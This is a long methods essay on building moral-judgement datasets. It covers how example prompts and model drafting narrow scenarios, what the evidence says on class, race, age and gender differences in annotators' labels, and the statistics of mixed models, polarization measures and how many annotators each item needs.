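Workers copy the examples they see. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 language datasets. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one obvious word pattern, and so did about 61% of the items workers then wrote. For instance, about 36% of the examples for one dataset began "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the collected questions. When the researchers collected items for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the patterns became much rarer.

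Showing workers more examples of the same kind may not help. Workers exaggerated the pattern in five datasets whose instructions had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a varied pool of examples, giving each writer a different random selection, and counting patterns as the work comes in. In a moral dataset, these patterns include subjects as well as opening words. The ETHICS qualification test for well-being used a cat, a coffee-shop job, a first date and a visit to the dentist. If those subjects are unusually common in the finished scenarios, the examples are a likely cause.

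Writers also draw on their own lives. Someone who has only rented can invent a scenario about a landlord, but will probably tell it from the tenant's side. A researcher can check for this by recording each writer's background and tallying which settings and roles each group writes about. People with the relevant experience should also read a sample. A care worker would notice if every scenario about care concerned theft or neglect and none concerned a confused patient who refuses to wash. Finding topics that no writer thought of is harder and requires comparing the scenarios with a list of topics from another source.

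### Scenarios drafted by models

Researchers now often have a language model write the first draft and people select or edit the results. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), three models drafted 600 dilemmas, and the researchers kept 60. With so few kept, the people choosing may shape the dataset as much as the models do. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) combined GPT-4's drafts with manual rewriting. For *Discerning What Matters* (2025), GPT-4o removed morally loaded language from existing scenarios, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12.

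Models also rework what people have written. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) used GPT-4o to condense evenly contested Scruples anecdotes to about 200 words each. This makes the anecdotes easier to compare but replaces the posters' own way of telling them.

Instructions can narrow a model's writing just as they narrow a person's. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* told its model to use generic names and places, to avoid cultural references. That removes distractions, but also makes it hard to write about obligations that exist in only some cultures. *MoReBench* (2025) prompted a model to expand short scenarios to 300–400 words and to include conflicting loyalties, time pressure and a choice that is "very difficult to decide". A dataset made this way will contain few of the small, easy decisions that most people make every day.

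Proebsting and Poliak gave language models the same instructions that workers had been given for writing sentences about photo captions. 94% of GPT-4's sentences fit their labels, compared with 93% of the workers'. But the models' sentences were much more predictable. A classifier that couldn't see the captions identified the correct label for 86% to 96% of the models' sentences, compared with 72% of the workers'. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. These models date from 2023, and the researchers deliberately did no filtering.

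Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Of the 750 metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. They point out that nobody has collected matching human answers, so it is unclear how much more repetitive models are than people.

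*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) compared model-written moral dilemmas with dilemmas that a model extracted from four nineteenth-century novels. The two sets were about equally varied by one measure, and the model-written set was more varied by another. This is encouraging, but four novels are a small sample of human situations, and the comparison did not include crowd writers.

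De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also used a logic program to check that the person in each dilemma could fulfil either duty alone but not both. In 20 of the first 130 model-written dilemmas (15%), the person could fulfil both, so there was no real conflict. Human review can catch similar faults. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) had annotators recheck published dilemmas and kept only those in which exactly one of the two actions broke the intended rule.

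If a dataset is meant to record people's moral lives, it is safer to have people supply the situations and use models to suggest variations or shorten long stories. People who edit a model's draft are likely to stay close to it, just as the workers who saw suggested themes stayed close to those themes.

### Improving a writing prompt

A general request for variety leaves the writer to decide what to vary. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) asked a model for "a diverse set of morally charged real-life scenarios" and let it choose the subjects. *Right vs. Right* (2024) instead controlled the spread of topics by assigning a domain and two conflicting values for each batch, an approach that also works with human writers.

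Here is a weak prompt for a crowd worker:

> Write a short scenario in which someone does something morally wrong.

A typical answer might be "I stole money from my friend's purse." The situation is a stock one, the word "stole" gives away the label, and almost everyone would agree with the verdict. A better prompt would be:

> Think of something that happened to you or someone you know at work, involving a favour between colleagues.
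>
> 1. In two or three sentences, describe what one person did and what they knew at the time. Change any details that could identify someone.
> 2. Write it again with one fact changed, so that you would judge the person differently.
> 3. Keep the two versions about the same length, and don't say in either whether the person was right.
>
> Other people may disagree with you about both versions, but this will not affect your pay.

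A writer might answer: "Dana covered my Saturday shift so that I could go to a wedding. When she asked me to cover hers, I said no because my son had a football match." In the second version, the son has a fever. The pair shows that this writer thinks a good enough reason can excuse someone from returning a favour. Readers can't infer the verdict from any single word, and annotators could reasonably disagree about the football match.

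The first line of the prompt should change from writer to writer. Twelve settings, eight relationships and six issues give 576 combinations, so using each one twice would yield 1,152 pairs. Some combinations will make little sense, and some writers will have no experience of the one they receive, so writers should be able to ask for another. Researchers should record these requests. If nearly all the writers skip prompts about caring for an elderly parent, for example, the researchers can next recruit people who have done so.

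## How age, race, education and class shape moral labels

Writers' backgrounds affect which scenarios a dataset contains. How much annotators' backgrounds affect the labels depends on the trait and the kind of item. Most researchers who compare demographic groups have asked annotators whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's reply is unsafe. Groups can disagree on those questions and still agree on whether lying or stealing is wrong, so this section starts with the evidence on moral acceptability.

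### Fifty workers on each rule

Forbes and colleagues made one of the few such comparisons on a large moral dataset. They had 50 workers label each of 400 rules from Social Chemistry 101, then used regression to estimate how each trait related to the answers with the other traits held constant. They compared answers to the same rule or action, so women could not appear stricter just because they had seen harsher rules. For politics, they used the voting record of each worker's state, not the worker's own views.

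The table gives coefficients per standard deviation of each trait, and a dash means no statistically significant effect.

| Trait | Guess at how many people agree with the judgement of the action | Cultural pressure felt | Judgement transcribed from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.104 | – | – |
| Living somewhere more urban | 0.085 | – | – |
| Larger household | 0.080 | – | – |
| Living in a more Democratic state | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
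| More education | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
| Income | – | – | – |
| Social class | – | – | – |
| Age | – | – | – |

These effects are small. If the guesses about agreement were coded from 0 to 4 as usual, women's guesses averaged about 0.2 points higher than men's, on a scale where one point separates "about 50%" from "about 75–90%".

None of the three columns records whether the worker thought the act was wrong. The education effect in the last column is odd, because workers were supposed to copy the judgement stated in the rule. Perhaps workers with more schooling translated phrases such as "it's understandable" into a slightly better score.

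The text also conflicts with the appendix table. According to the text, women and younger workers chose better judgements, but the table shows no significant effect for either. The text also links higher income to higher guesses about agreement, but the only significant income coefficient is negative (−0.027) and is for guesses about the rule as a whole.

The table leaves out race, although Forbes and colleagues recorded it. A null result would have been weak evidence that race makes no difference, because the sample had only about ten Black workers and about 122 white ones. With groups of that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the workers' average answers. That is a very large difference, and the test is more likely to miss smaller ones. The null result for age is weak for a similar reason, because few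 of the workers were over 50.

### Class and harmless offences

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) reported the largest class differences on record in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* They interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the rich south and Recife in the poorer north-east. In each city, half the people came from a higher social class and half from a lower one.

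The interviewers told five stories about acts that many people find offensive but hurt nobody. In one, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. The other three are about a broken promise to a dying mother, a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. The table shows the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories.

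| Adults | Wrong, at least a little | The person should be stopped or punished | A country where this is the custom has a bad custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, lower class | 85% | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 40% | 19% | 14% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 78% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 59% | 34% | 29% |
| Recife, lower class | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, higher class | 63% | 35% | 26% |

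In Philadelphia, 80% of lower-class adults and 10% of higher-class adults wanted someone to stop or punish a hypothetical family that ate its dog. Differences this large would change a dataset's labels.

Haidt and colleagues found that lower-class adults did not see significantly more harm in the stories than higher-class adults did. The class gap also remained when the researchers kept only the answers of people who had called a story both harmless and upsetting. In Philadelphia, 78% of these answers from lower-class adults favored stopping or punishing the person, compared with 16% from higher-class adults.

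Race cannot explain the whole class gap either. In Philadelphia all the higher-class participants were white and all the lower-class ones were Black, and Recife's classes also differed in ancestry. But everyone in the Porto Alegre groups was white, and the gap there was still 19 to 35 points, depending on the question.

"Class" is harder to define here. The higher-class adults were students at three universities. The lower-class adults were people outside a McDonald's in a poor part of Philadelphia, night-school students in Recife, and maids, gardeners and other manual workers in Porto Alegre. These groups differed in schooling, income, occupation and much else, and Haidt and colleagues did not try to separate the causes. The Porto Alegre workers also worked in the homes of participating students, so some may have given answers they thought respectable. The children came from public and private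 schools, which avoids this problem, and they also showed a class gap.

Haidt writes on his website that the differences between classes within each country were larger than those between Brazil and the United States. That is true of the adults, whose answers about stopping or punishing the person differed by 32 points on average between classes and by about 6 between countries. Among the children, class and country made about the same difference.

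The stories were also chosen to divide people. In another story, a girl pushed a boy off a swing and hurt him, and at least 77% of every adult group wanted someone to stop or punish her. So a shortage of working-class annotators probably matters little for items about theft or assault, but more for items about sex, food, respect for the dead or national symbols.

### Later evidence on class

Castilla-Estévez (2025), in *An explanation of social conflict?*, pooled studies that used questionnaires based on moral foundations theory. These questionnaires measure how much considerations such as loyalty or purity matter to people in general. In data from more than 285,000 people, more educated people cared slightly less about authority (a correlation of −0.09), loyalty (−0.08) and purity (−0.08). Education accounts for under 1% of the variation in each. Correlations with income and socioeconomic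 status were smaller still.

Castilla-Estévez's conclusion that class plays no relevant role in moral differences goes too far because, as the paper itself notes, most of the data came from people between the lower-middle and upper-middle class. Haidt and colleagues had compared groups much further apart. People may also rate "purity" alike in the abstract but disagree about a specific case such as the dog scenario. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that a pool of moderately educated people from the middle of the income range will not show the class differences that a wider pool would.

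Other studies used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Tutic, Haiser and Krumpal (2024), in *Social class and moral judgment*, separately measured people's preference for the best overall outcome and their respect for rules against harming someone. Upper-class people favoured the best outcome slightly more and respected the rules less, and the difference in respect for the rules was clearer. By contrast, *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports no link between demographic traits and dilemma judgements in three fairly large samples. People who felt little concern for others were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, whatever their background.

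Class effects may not carry over from one country to another. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* found that higher-class people felt more in control of their lives in the United States, France and Switzerland, but slightly less in India. Although this finding concerns feelings of control rather than moral judgements, it is a good reason not to correct an Indian dataset with class effects measured in the United States.

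### Age, gender, race and politics in judgements of acts

The studies that asked about acts mostly found little difference by other traits. Haidt and colleagues found no gender differences among adults or children. Children were much more likely than adults to call a foreign custom bad (69% of cases against 39%), but they were 10 to 12 years old, so this doesn't show whether crowd workers aged 25 and 70 would judge differently.

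*Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)* tested whether people's politics affected how wrong they found the behaviour in short videos. The estimated effect of overall political orientation was −0.05 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.08), so any average effect was probably small. According to the paper, people with different politics may still disagree about particular videos.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 answers by asking ten annotators per scenario which of two actions was preferable. Each action expressed or opposed some trait. All the recorded demographic groups chose the actions that expressed the trait at similar rates. These rates are averages over many scenarios, which can hide differences between groups. For example, if older people favour bluntness at work and younger people favour it among friends, their totals can match. Annotators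 may also prefer one action without finding the other wrong.

This evidence is weakest on race. The study that found the biggest differences did not separate race from class in two of its three cities, and the one large regression on a moral dataset reported no results for race. For most contested moral items, nobody yet knows whether Black and white Americans of the same age and education would label them differently.

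### Offensive comments

Research on offensive language has much better data on race and age. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) released POPQUORN, a dataset labelled by Americans recruited through Prolific to match the national mix of sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very), with each person rating about 50.

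Compared with Asian raters scoring the same comment, Black raters gave offensiveness scores 0.18 points higher, white raters 0.10 points lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower. The gap between Black and white raters was about 0.29 points. Pei and Jurgens warn that a system trained on white people's labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black readers.

Part of this gap could come from how people use rating scales. In another part of POPQUORN, Black participants rated the same emails as more polite than other groups did. Both results would appear if Black participants tended to choose higher numbers on rating scales. Having raters compare comments in pairs would avoid this problem.

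Pei and Jurgens also found that white raters' average scores correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They infer that the original annotators were probably white. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings, so in a nationally representative sample about one would come from a Black rater and five or six from white raters. An average of five or six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it would correlate better with almost any other score.

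Age had an uneven effect. Compared with raters aged 18 to 25, those between 25 and 39 scored comments 0.14 to 0.19 points lower, those aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher, and those over 65 scored them 0.12 points higher. A regression that fits a straight line through age would miss much of this pattern. Forbes and colleagues entered age as a single number, which may be another reason they found no effect.

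Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, but when Pei and Jurgens gave 459 other people a reading test, those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those who had stopped at high school. Long or awkwardly written moral scenarios could therefore produce differences between education groups that reflect reading ability rather than moral views.

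Men and women gave almost the same ratings. Non-binary raters scored comments 0.24 points lower than men, but they are a small group in any national sample.

D3code, a dataset that Davani, Díaz and colleagues released in 2024, extends such comparisons beyond the United States. More than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of about 4,500 English sentences and answered a questionnaire on moral values. Ratings differed considerably between regions, and people's moral values helped explain the differences.

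### A moral question about comments

The CADE corpus comes closer to moral judgement. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) asked 57 unpaid students, activists and researchers to rate YouTube comments about six celebrities involved in controversies, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). The annotators first read a summary of each controversy and watched a news report, so they had more context than most crowd workers get. They still agreed much less on acceptability (an alpha of 0.22) than on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity (0.50).

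Lo and colleagues also gave the annotators a moral foundations questionnaire. Gender, age and occupation did not correlate significantly with the scores. The researchers then grouped people by their scores instead, into groups of 41 and 16. The smaller group cared more about loyalty, authority and purity.

Both groups gave an average rating of 2.03 because their differences on individual topics cancelled out. The smaller group was stricter (2.27 against 2.05) on comments about Ellen DeGeneres, whom staff had accused of bullying, and more lenient (1.66 against 1.78) on comments about Andrew Tate, whom prosecutors had accused of sexual assault. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would conclude that moral outlook made no difference.

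The difference between women and men also depended on whom the comments were about. Women averaged 2.07 overall and men 1.96, but women averaged 0.24 higher than men for comments about the actor Halle Bailey and 0.04 lower for comments about Tate.

These results are suggestive at best. Lo and colleagues compared five pairings of groups on two questions for six celebrities, which makes 60 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if the groups didn't differ. Nearly all the annotators were under about 45, most were white and 38 were Italian, so the corpus provides little evidence about age and none about race.

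### Why a trait says little about one person

A difference between group averages is compatible with a great deal of variation inside each group. Suppose 70% of older annotators and 60% of younger ones call an act wrong, with equal numbers in each group. The best guess for any individual is "wrong", whatever their age, so knowing the age doesn't improve a single prediction. Age accounts for about 1% of the variation in these labels:

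0.05² / (0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.011

The numerator is the squared distance of each group from the overall average of 65%, and the denominator is the total variance of a yes/no label with that average.

The same ten-point gap can still change a dataset's majority labels. If 55% of older annotators and 45% of younger ones call an act wrong, the label depends on whether the researcher hired more older or younger annotators. Demographic skew can therefore affect a dataset even when demographic traits barely help predict one person's answer.

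Class was a stronger predictor in Philadelphia, where the harmless acts were called wrong in 85% of lower-class answers and 40% of higher-class ones. By the same calculation, class accounts for about 22% of the variation in answers, and knowing a person's class would raise the accuracy of a best guess at their answer from about 63% to 73%. However, these figures come from extreme groups and unusual stories.

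Ratings of everyday toxic language usually vary more between individuals than between groups. A 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues collected ratings of hateful comments from crowd workers in 50 countries. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reports that these ratings differed significantly between countries but more between individuals.

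In 2023, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues built models to predict each annotator's labels for toxic comments. Adding components for groups such as women or older people did not significantly improve the predictions. They describe expecting an improvement as an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average of their group. In 2025, Orlikowski and others trained language models on annotators' demographics for five tasks. This did improve the models, but mainly because they learned the labelling patterns of particular annotators, who were identifiable from their combination of traits.

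Annotators' attitudes often predict their labels better than demographics such as race do. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators who were conservative or who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Recording only annotators' race would miss much of this difference.

Hettiachchi and colleagues found larger effects for attitudes than for gender when 109 Mechanical Turk workers labelled tweets for misogynistic hate speech. In the first round, which asked for a yes or no, right-leaning workers tagged 42% of tweets and left-leaning workers tagged 29%. Women tagged 42% and men 31%, but the gender difference was not significant in the second round, which asked for the type of hate speech. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a patronising belief that women need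 men's protection, tagged more tweets in both rounds (correlations of 0.34 and 0.50).

That direction is surprising, and careless answers might explain part of it. In the first round, someone clicking at random would tag about half the tweets, more than most workers did. In the second round, where five of the six options were types of hate speech, they would tag about 83%. They would also score near the middle on a sexism questionnaire, which could place them above careful workers who rejected its statements. Two attention checks had removed nine people, but such checks don't catch everyone who answers carelessly.

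Labels can also hide differences in opinion. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine workers, most of whom put the task's instructions ahead of their own views because they wanted to be paid. One worker thought customers were not looking for opinions. A group that privately disagrees with the instructions may therefore produce the same labels as everyone else.

### Testing for a group effect

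A simple comparison of averages has two problems. Groups may have labelled different items, and each annotator supplies many labels that share that person's habits. A mixed model deals with both. For annotator *j* and item *i*, it is

label = β₀ + β₁ × groupⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here β₁ is the average difference between two groups. The item term uᵢ measures how bad people in general find item *i*, and the annotator term vⱼ measures how strict annotator *j* is compared with others in the same group. The residual eᵢⱼ covers everything else, including carelessness and a person's particular reaction to one item. For yes/no labels, researchers use the logistic version, which models the odds that an annotator labels an item "wrong".

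Leaving out the annotator term makes a study look more certain than it is. If each person labels *m* items, and a share ρ of the variation left after the item term comes from annotators' general strictness, the variance of the estimated group difference is too small by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Pei and Jurgens included a term for the comment in their model but not for the rater. Each rater scored about 50 comments, so if the correlation between scores from the same rater (ρ) were 0.2, the true variances would be about 10.8 times those reported and the standard errors about 3.3 times. The coefficient for Black raters would then be about 1.2 standard errors from zero instead of 4.1, and chance could not be ruled out. The coefficient for ages 60 to 64 would be borderline. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but the data are public, so anyone can refit the model with a term for the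 rater.

The same concern applies to Social Chemistry's regression, since Forbes and colleagues mention no term for the worker. At most 137 people supplied the 20,000 sets of answers, 50 for each of 400 rules. The film-set study used terms for both the participant and the video, which makes its null result on politics easier to trust.

Researchers can also use the model to estimate how much annotators' traits matter. Suppose that, before adding any traits, the variance is 0.6 for items, 0.3 for annotators and 0.6 for the remainder. Annotators' general strictness accounts for 0.3/1.5, or 20%, of the variation. If adding age, race, education and class reduces the annotator variance to 0.27, these traits explain a tenth of the differences in strictness and 2% of all the variation. Researchers should report both figures, because the same effect sounds more important as "a tenth" than as "2%".

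The CADE ratings show why a single average difference between groups is not enough. Researchers can let the group difference, β₁, vary by item and estimate its spread. If the average is near zero but the spread is wide, the groups disagree in different directions on different items. Reading the items at each end of the spread will usually show what the disagreement is about.

A trait's effect can depend on another trait. Among the adults Haidt and colleagues studied, the class gap in calling the acts wrong was 45 points in Philadelphia, 28 in Recife and 19 in Porto Alegre. A model with only separate terms for city and class would have estimated the same class gap for all three cities. Researchers can add a term that multiplies the two traits, but combining traits quickly leaves few people in each group. Social Chemistry probably had only about three Black workers in their twenties, too few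 to learn much about that group with any model.

**Correcting for many tests.** Social Chemistry's regression tested eight traits against four outcomes, for a total of 32 tests. If no trait had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of at least one result below the 5% threshold. Forbes and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.0016 in this case.

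Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, while all three are significant under Holm. Researchers should choose the traits and outcomes before seeing the labels, because neither method corrects for unreported tests.

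### Separating group splits from other splits

Averages can also hide a group's role in a split opinion. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) therefore measure polarization in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, where an item's labels form two or more separate peaks. Suppose 100 annotators use a five-point scale, and the counts for points 1 to 5 are 40, 10, 5, 10 and 35. The highest peak is at 1. If it were the only peak, the counts would keep falling after it, but they rise again, with the largest rise, 25, between points 4 and 5. Dividing that rise by the height of the main peak gives a score of 25/40, or about 0.63. A score of 0 means there is only one peak.

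If nearly all the 1s came from men and nearly all the 5s from women, each group on its own would have one peak. To see whether gender does more than any other split would, the method works like this:

1. Calculate the polarization within one group, such as women, on every item that is polarized overall, and take the average.
2. Divide the annotators at random into groups of the same sizes many times, and average the polarization within those groups.
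3. Subtract the random average from the real one and divide by 1 minus the random average.

The result is 0 if the group is about as divided as a random group of the same size. Comparing the group with random groups matters because a small group can have one peak by luck.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also look for polarization that no grouping of annotators could explain. They search all groups of at least three annotators for the least polarized one, and call the polarization that remains in it inherent. For example, if five people answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every group of three or more still has a second peak, and the least polarized group scores 0.5.

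They found inherent polarization in two datasets with about five or six annotators per comment, but none in DICES, which has far more. They suggest that the smaller datasets may lack members of some unknown group. A simpler explanation is that inherent polarization is zero by definition when at least 11 people use a five-point scale, however deeply they disagree. At least three of them must have given the same answer, and three people who gave the same answer always have a polarization of 0.

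DICES has two sets of chatbot conversations, one of 350 with 123 safety ratings each and one of 990 with about 73 each. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used the ratings of whether the chatbot's reply was biased. Scores can run from −1 to 1, and these were the significant ones:

| Trait | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | African American −0.04, Asian 0.07 | African American 0.09, Latino −0.13, white −0.12, other 0.08 |
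| Age | – | Generation Z 0.06, Generation X and older −0.05 |
| Gender | – | Men 0.03, women −0.03 |
| Education | – | High school or less −0.08 |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that race and gender consistently cause polarization. The scores are small, though, and the one for African American raters changed sign between the two datasets.

The significance test probably makes these results look stronger than they are. As the paper describes it, the test compares the average score of the random splits with the real score. Researchers can make that average as precise as they like by running more random splits. With 100 of them, a real score only a fifth of a standard deviation from the random average would reach the usual threshold for significance. A better test would count how many random splits produce a score at least as extreme as the real one. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried a test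 of this kind but found it took too much computing.

The paper also explains negative scores backwards. By the formula, a group whose members agree with one another scores below zero because it is less divided than a random group, but the paper treats a negative score as evidence of division within the group. Anyone using the method should first test it on made-up data in which two groups clearly disagree, then read each group's real label distributions for the most polarized items.

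## How many annotators each item needs

Most moral datasets have too few labels to show how opinion divides on a single item, let alone how it divides within one group. ETHICS collected five labels per item, and most rules in Social Chemistry 101 had one. Five labels are usually enough to identify a clear majority, but they give little information about a close split and almost none about a small minority. In the calculations below, K is the number of annotators per item and N is the number of items.

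### Majorities and splits on a single item

The table shows what K annotators, drawn at random from the target population, can reveal about one item. A coin toss settles ties.

| K | 95% margin if opinion is evenly split | Chance of finding the right majority if opinion is 60–40 | The same if opinion is 70–30 | Chance of missing a group that makes up 7% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±44 points | 68% | 84% | 70% |
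| 10 | ±31 points | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| 20 | ±22 points | 81% | 97% | 23% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 92% | over 99% | 3% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 98% | over 99% | under 0.1% |

The margins come from the formula

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / K)

where *p* is the share of the population that would call the act wrong. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many annotators. The formula is rough for very small panels, but an exact calculation is no more encouraging. If opinion is evenly divided, five annotators will produce some result between four to one for "wrong" and four to one against it 94% of the time.

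The more people agree on an item, the fewer annotators it needs. If 90% of people would call an act wrong, the majority among five annotators will match that view 99% of the time, so most extra labels would be wasted. For an item that splits people 60–40, a 95% chance of matching the majority view takes about 65 annotators, and for a 55–45 split it takes about 270. Few researchers would pay for that many, and the split on such an item is more informative than the majority view.

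Small panels can also make a dataset look more varied than it is. Suppose opinion on every item is split 70–30. With five annotators per item, about 17% of the items will look unanimous and about 16% will have a majority for the less common answer. A researcher who sorted these items into "clear" and "contested" would mostly be sorting them by chance. The average over the dataset would still be accurate, because the errors tend to cancel out.

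### How reliable an average is

Sometimes a researcher only needs to put items in order, from the least acceptable act to the most. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable that order will be:

R = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single annotator, the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between items. *R* is the reliability of the average of K annotators. If *r* is 0.2, five annotators give a reliability of 0.56, and it takes 16 to reach 0.8:

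16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2 / 4 = 0.8

For graded ratings, Krippendorff's alpha is usually close to *r*, so researchers can get a first estimate of *r* from the alpha of a similar published dataset. Acceptability ratings of YouTube comments about celebrities had an alpha of 0.22, so each comment would need about 15 annotators for a reliability of 0.8. Ratings of the pictured scenarios in MM-SCALE had an alpha of 0.74, so three annotators per scenario gave a reliability of about 0.9.

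A high *R* is easy to overinterpret. With the 16 annotators in the example, the margin of error on an evenly split item is still nearly 25 percentage points. *R* also depends on the items, so the same annotators will seem less reliable on a dataset of contested cases than on one that ranges from murder to running a blender at 5am, because contested cases differ less from one another. And the formula counts all disagreement as error, including real moral differences.

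### Training a model to predict the split

A training dataset can have fewer labels per item than these margins suggest it needs, because a model learns from many items and some of the errors cancel out. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained language models on 2,179 of the pairs, using labels from between 3 and 100 randomly chosen annotators, and tested them on other pairs.

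The table shows how much of the possible improvement was achieved at each K, where 0% is a model trained only on majority labels and 100% is a model trained on all 100 labels per item.

| K | Matching how people split | Identifying which items people disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

For the middle column, Kohli measured the distance between the model's predicted distribution and the 100 people's answers. This distance depends mostly on the size of the largest group, which a few annotators can estimate fairly well. For the last column, Kohli checked whether the model was most uncertain about the items on which people disagreed most. The result of this check also depends on the smaller groups, which small samples often miss.

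A cheap alternative is to make every majority label a little less certain by giving some of its probability to the other answers. Kohli tried five versions of this, and none helped the model identify contested items. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with plain majority labels, compared with 0.64 for the full set of labels. A model can't learn which items are contested from labels that are all equally uncertain. Adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers before calculating the shares was more useful. It made ten annotators almost as good as 100 for matching the split, though it didn't significantly help with identifying contested items.

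Judging whether one sentence follows from another is very different from moral judgement, and Kohli expects the general pattern to carry over but not the exact numbers. The pattern did appear in DICES-990, the set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, where three annotators per item were enough for 90% of the improvement in matching the split and 62% of the improvement in identifying contested items. Kohli also used all the available annotators when choosing the best version of each model, so a project with only ten per item might do somewhat worse.

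### Seeing what one group thinks

If a group makes up 7% of the population, five random annotators will include none of its members 70% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, a researcher needs 42 annotators per item. But one member can't represent the group's views. Estimating the group's view of an item to within 10 points takes about 96 members. A random sample would need nearly 1,400 people to contain that many, so recruiting directly from the group is far cheaper.

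Comparing groups takes still more people, because both estimates contain error. When answers split nearly evenly, detecting a 20-point difference on one item with 80% probability takes about 98 people in each group, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 392. About 15 people from each class would usually be enough to detect the 45-point gap between social classes in Philadelphia.

Few researchers can afford 392 people per group on every item, but researchers can often answer a broader question by combining items. Suppose five members of a group label each of 200 items, giving 1,000 labels. If 1,000 different people supplied them, the margin on the group's average answer would be about 3 points. If 20 people labelled 50 items each, and the correlation between labels from the same person were again 0.2, the margin would be about 10 points. A researcher comparing groups should therefore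 recruit more members of each group before asking the same members for more labels.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested how many annotators their measure of polarization needs. They drew random samples of annotators, starting with three per comment, and repeated this 30 times for each sample size to see how much the result varied. The variation fell quickly at first, but only slightly after about 20 annotators. They conclude that 20 per item is enough, though some variation remained at every sample size.

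Twenty annotators per item is a sensible place to stop, but the result doesn't mean that estimates suddenly become accurate there. With almost any average, each added annotator reduces the error less than the one before. Going from 5 annotators to 20 halves the error, and halving it again takes another 60. The evidence beyond a handful of annotators also comes only from DICES, the one dataset Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos knew of with so many annotators per item. Their measure averages over a whole dataset, so it can't show how many annotators a single item needs. It also requires at least three labels from a group, and 20 random annotators will include, on average, only one or two members of a group that makes up 7% of the pool. A random panel would need 88 people for a 95% chance of including at least three.

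### More items or more annotators

With a fixed budget, every extra annotator per item means fewer items. A researcher who can afford 5,000 labels could have 1,000 items with 5 annotators each or 100 items with 50 each.

If the aim is to find out which of two AI models gives better answers on average, the arithmetic favours more items. Let *I* be how much the real difference between the models varies from item to item, and *L* how much one annotator's judgement of that difference varies on the same item, both measured as variances. With *B* labels in total, each from a different person, the variance of the estimated average difference is

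(K × I + L) / B

This variance is smallest when K is 1. If *I* and *L* are equal, using five annotators per item makes it three times as large as using one. A second opinion on an old item helps less than a first opinion on a new item, because the new item also shows how the models handle another situation.

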